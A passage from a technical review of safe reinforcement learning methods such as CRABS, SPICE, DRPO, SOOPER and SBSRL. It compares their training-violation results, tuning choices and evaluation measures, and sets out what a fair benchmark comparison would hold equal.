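Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four tasks with only two to four state variables. The tasks were to keep a pole upright, hold it at the steepest angle its motor could sustain, move a cart sideways without tipping over the pole on it, and swing a pole as far as possible without letting it drop to the horizontal. In all but the upright task, the behaviour that earns the most reward comes close to violating the safety constraint.

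CRABS had no violations in four runs per task and earned reasonable rewards. The baselines had at least 80 unsafe episodes even on the simple pendulum. On three of the tasks, SQRL and Recovery RL were about as unsafe as soft actor-critic with a fixed penalty. On the swinging task, they were less safe than soft actor-critic, and neither learned a good policy.

The methods started with different information. SQRL and Recovery RL received 40,000 recorded steps, half from a random policy and half from CRABS's safe starting policy, and Luo and Ma did not count the violations in them. They also did not count any violations during the 100,000-step soft actor-critic run that produced CRABS's starting policy, which was the first safe version from that run. On the two cart tasks, CRABS's first dynamics model learned from 500 safe episodes, which contained more than 12 times as much data as the baselines'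 recordings if they ran for the full 1,000 steps. CRABS also had a formula for the unsafe states, while the safety critics had to learn from labels which states were unsafe.

Starting with a safe policy does not fully explain the result, because soft actor-critic and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) also started with one and still had many violations. So did a version of CRABS with a handcrafted certificate, which suggests that learning the certificate matters.

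The settings were also unfavourable to the safety critics. Luo and Ma used a safety discount of 0.6 and a risk threshold of 0.5. With these values, an agent rejects an action that leads to certain failure only when the failure is one step ahead, which is very late for tasks that reward staying near the edge of the safe region. Recovery RL's code fixes the weight on randomness in soft actor-critic, whereas Luo and Ma's implementation adjusts it during training. They suspect this is why their soft actor-critic did better. If so, part of the gap is not due to the safety critics.

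It is unclear how far CRABS can scale. Luo and Ma found it harder to learn sufficiently accurate dynamics models with more state variables, and a single run of the swinging task already took about 60 hours.

### SPICE and a rebuilt conservative critic

Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, compared their method, SPICE, with CPO and a version of CSC. SPICE trains its policy on imagined rollouts, as MBPO does, and uses the same dynamics model to check each action. It replaces the model near the current state with a linear approximation and an error margin. It then works backwards from the requirement that the next five states be safe to derive limits on the next five actions. These limits are the "weakest precondition", a term from program verification for the least restrictive requirement that still guarantees the desired result. SPICE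 changes the proposed action as little as possible to satisfy these limits.

For example, suppose a car travels at speed 0.9 and must not exceed 1. An acceleration of $a$ adds $0.1a$ to its speed at each step, and an unpredictable disturbance adds up to 0.01. Looking two steps ahead, SPICE requires

$$0.9 + 0.1a_0 + 0.1a_1 + 0.02 \le 1,$$

so the two accelerations can add up to at most 0.8. If the policy proposes $a_0 = 1$ and the car can coast but not brake, SPICE reduces the acceleration to 0.8.

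The original CSC code was not available, so Anderson and colleagues built their own version, CSC-MBPO, which differs from SPICE only in how it checks actions. In CSC-MBPO, a conservative critic rates each proposed action, and the agent samples again until it finds an acceptable one. Comparing the two programs isolates the effect of the check, but CSC-MBPO is not the method that Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested. In particular, it lacks their small trust-region updates, which may have provided much of the original method's protection.

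The table gives the number of training violations on ten tasks, from experiments with nine seeds.

| Task | CPO | CSC-MBPO | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle 2 | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Obstacle | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Noisy road, 2D | 286 | 37 | 31 |
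| Road, 2D | 103 | 64 | 41 |
| Noisy road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13,727 | 8,181 | 4,607 |

Anderson and colleagues report that SPICE had 73% fewer violations than CSC-MBPO. This figure comes from the geometric mean of the violation ratios for each task. The reduction in total violations is 44%. The geometric mean gives great weight to the "Mountain car" and "Obstacle" tasks, where SPICE had almost no violations. Without those two tasks, the reduction by geometric mean is only 8%.

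The rebuilt critic was safer than SPICE on three tasks. Anderson and colleagues suggest that SPICE's linear approximation may be too crude for those tasks, and that the critic can anticipate failures more than five steps away. Giving SPICE a longer horizon led to more violations on several tasks, because errors accumulated until no sequence of actions satisfied the limits and a simple backup controller had to take over.

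The two methods earned similar returns, so SPICE did not gain its advantage by sacrificing task performance. But it had more information, because it needs the safe region specified as a set of linear inequalities, while a safety critic can learn from a yes-or-no failure signal.

### Conservative critics against Safe MBPO

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, tested CSC, plain MBPO and Safe MBPO together. Their own method, DRPO, has a critic that estimates how badly the agent will break a constraint instead of how likely it is to fail:

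$$Q_h(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s,a) + \gamma \max\{h(s,a),\, Q_h(s',a')\}$$

In this equation, $h$ is the signed distance from the limit, negative on the safe side and positive on the unsafe side. The dynamics model is uncertain, so the critic outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The agent accepts an action only if the mean plus one or two standard deviations is at most zero. With a mean of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.06, it would accept the action under the one-deviation rule (−0.04) and reject it under the two-deviation rule (0.02). After a rejection, a second policy trained only for safety takes over, much as in Recovery RL.

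The four tasks were the cart task from Luo and Ma, a simulated drone that had to follow a circle without flying too high or too low, and two Safety Gym tasks in which a robot had to reach a goal among five hazards. With five seeds each, DRPO had the fewest training violations on every task, sometimes with a slightly lower return. All three model-based methods, even plain MBPO, which has no safety measures, had fewer training violations than the model-free methods, which included CSC.

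A violation ended the episode during training. On the cart task, where rewards are never negative, ending an episode early can only reduce the agent's future reward, so an agent that learns quickly can learn to avoid violations without being told to. A count of training violations therefore partly measures how fast a method learns, and a model-free safety critic is at a disadvantage in a comparison that lasts only 50 to 100 episodes.

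Yu and colleagues measured return, violations per evaluation episode and total training violations separately, which makes such effects easier to see. They also counted violations during the random steps that filled the replay buffers before training. They left out Recovery RL because it needs offline data, and CRABS because it needs a safe starting policy, which is hard to obtain for complex tasks. But DRPO itself had more information than CSC, because its critic learns from the distance to the limit, while CSC's critic learns only from whether the agent has failed.

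### SOOPER and sampling-based safe RL

Two papers from 2026 start every method from the same prior knowledge. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, needs a backup policy that is already safe, which designers can train in a simulator or on recorded data. At each step $t$, the agent adds the discounted cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come, and follows its own policy only if the sum stays below the limit:

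$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

Here $Q_c$ is the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the backup policy, plus a penalty for the model's uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 6. The agent takes the proposed action if the second term is 3, and switches to the backup policy if it is 5.

The agent trains on imagined rollouts that stop wherever the backup policy would take over. There, the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the backup policy would earn from that point on. If the estimate is 20 and the agent could earn 50 by a safe route of its own, it learns to take that route. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which improves the model, so the backup policy steps in less often.

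The tests of SOOPER included five simulated tasks in which the backup policy had been trained under slightly wrong dynamics. SOOPER was the only method to stay within the cost limit throughout training on all five. The baselines were SAILR, which also switches to a backup policy, and two general solvers for constrained problems, CRPO and a primal-dual method. All four methods started with the same backup policy.

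*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduces SBSRL, which has no backup policy to take over during an episode. Instead, it draws $M$ versions of the dynamics that are consistent with the data, and chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward that meets the cost limit in all of them:

$$J_c(\pi, f^m) \le d - \Delta \quad \text{for } m = 1, \dots, M$$

The proof requires enough samples for at least one to be very close to the true dynamics, and the margin $\Delta$ covers the remaining difference. The policy must also visit a minimum amount of uncertainty, so that the agent keeps learning about the environment. The agent drops this requirement once no safe policy can meet it.

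The proof requires far more samples than anyone could use. The number grows exponentially with the number of state variables and with the square of $B$, a bound on how far the prior model can be from the truth. With four state variables, $B = 3$ and a 5% chance of missing the true dynamics, the formula requires at least 200 million samples. The experiments used 30 samples with Gaussian processes, a kind of statistical model that the theory covers, and five with neural networks, which it doesn't.

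The neural-network version of SBSRL performed well against MBPO and SOOPER on five simulated tasks. Each method had 25 online runs, five from each of the same five offline training runs. SBSRL kept its cost within the limit in every training episode and earned more reward than the safe baselines, while MBPO exceeded the limit on some tasks. A version of SBSRL that averaged its critics' predictions, much as Safe MBPO does, was less reliable, which is direct evidence that averaging over an ensemble can hide danger.

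"Safe" has a weaker meaning here than for CRABS. In an experiment with a real remote-controlled car, the cost was the energy lost in collisions with tyres, and the limit deliberately allowed light contact. The recorded data for the simulated tasks could also include unsafe behaviour that no violation count includes. Four people worked on both SOOPER and SBSRL, so they probably ran SOOPER competently, but an independent group still needs to test the result.

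### Which SQRL the papers tested

Most of the published SQRL baseline results in these comparisons come from code that Thananjeyan and colleagues wrote for the Recovery RL paper. Thomas and colleagues used this code to evaluate Safe MBPO, and Luo and Ma used it to evaluate CRABS. The code keeps SQRL's critic, action filter and Lagrangian term, but replaces training on an easier task with offline data that contain violations. Those data train only the critic, so the agent starts without the task policy that the original method learns on the easier task and carries over to the new one.

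Recovery RL's version of SQRL was not a careless copy, since Krishnan Srinivasan and Chelsea Finn worked on both papers. But the results don't show how well SQRL works when designers have a suitable practice environment, which is the situation it was made for.

The tuning favoured Recovery RL more clearly. Thananjeyan and colleagues first chose the safety discount and risk threshold that worked best for their own method, then used the same values for its rivals. They still tuned the penalty weight for the Lagrangian and penalty methods, but tuned nothing specifically for SQRL. Luo and Ma later found that the Lagrange multiplier was very important to SQRL's results, and tried five values between 3 and 300.

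The same discount and threshold need not suit both methods. SQRL may need an earlier warning because it has no recovery policy. Three papers report similar results for SQRL, but they share one implementation and much of its tuning procedure, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Thananjeyan and colleagues ranked methods by the ratio of successes to violations, and tuned every method to maximise that ratio. Luo and Ma counted violations, as did Anderson and colleagues. The experiments in the SOOPER and SBSRL papers tested whether costs stayed within a limit. These three measures can each favour a different agent.

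Suppose three agents train for 1,000 episodes each, and the designers allow violations in at most 1% of episodes.

| Agent | Successes | Violations | (1 + successes) / (1 + violations) | Within the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 0 | 41.0 | Yes |
| Moderate | 500 | 9 | 50.1 | Yes |
| Bold | 950 | 14 | 63.4 | No |

The bold agent has the best ratio, and the cautious agent has the fewest violations. Among the agents within the limit, the moderate one has the most successes. The bold agent may be the best choice if a violation scratches some paint, but only the cautious agent is acceptable if a violation kills someone.

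Whether an agent passes can also depend on when its violations happen. If all nine of the moderate agent's violations happened in the first 100 episodes, its failure rate was 9% then. The agent would fail a test that applied the limit throughout training, as the SOOPER and SBSRL papers do, but pass one that applied it only to the overall average.

Uncounted violations can matter more than any of these choices. Half of the recorded steps in the CRABS comparison came from a random policy. If that policy dropped the pole every 50 steps, its 20,000 steps would contain 400 uncounted violations, five times the minimum of 80 that Luo and Ma report for the baselines on the pendulum.

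### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A fair comparison would give every method the same prior knowledge, including recorded data, a safe starting policy and any formula for unsafe states. Some methods can't use all of these, so researchers could count the violations and real steps needed to produce what each method does use. The count for CRABS would include those from the soft actor-critic run that produced its starting policy, and the count for Recovery RL would include its deliberate collisions.

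The methods should also use the same underlying learning algorithm and the same number of steps in the real environment, and each should get an equal amount of tuning for its own discount, threshold or penalty. On a real robot, the tuning runs would also cause violations, so those should be counted too. Successes, training violations and the final policy's violations are more useful reported separately than combined into a single ratio.

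Rebuilding methods on the same underlying algorithm can mean they are no longer tested as originally designed. CSC-MBPO tests a conservative critic well as a filter, but it is a poor test of the complete CSC algorithm. Researchers could resolve this by running both the original and the rebuilt version, if the original code is available.

Recent papers seldom run the complete versions of the older safety-critic methods. The SOOPER paper cites SQRL, Recovery RL, CSC and Safe MBPO as methods that scale well but differ in how safe they are during training, and tests none of them. SBSRL's baselines were MBPO, SOOPER and ActSafe, an earlier model-based method that explores before it pursues reward. General constrained algorithms have lasted longer as baselines, especially Lagrangian methods, which remain common and appear in the experiments of Mestres and colleagues and of Low and colleagues. Researchers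 now mostly rebuild the safety critics as components to swap in, as Shithil and Liu did with SQRL's critic and Li and colleagues did with Recovery RL's.
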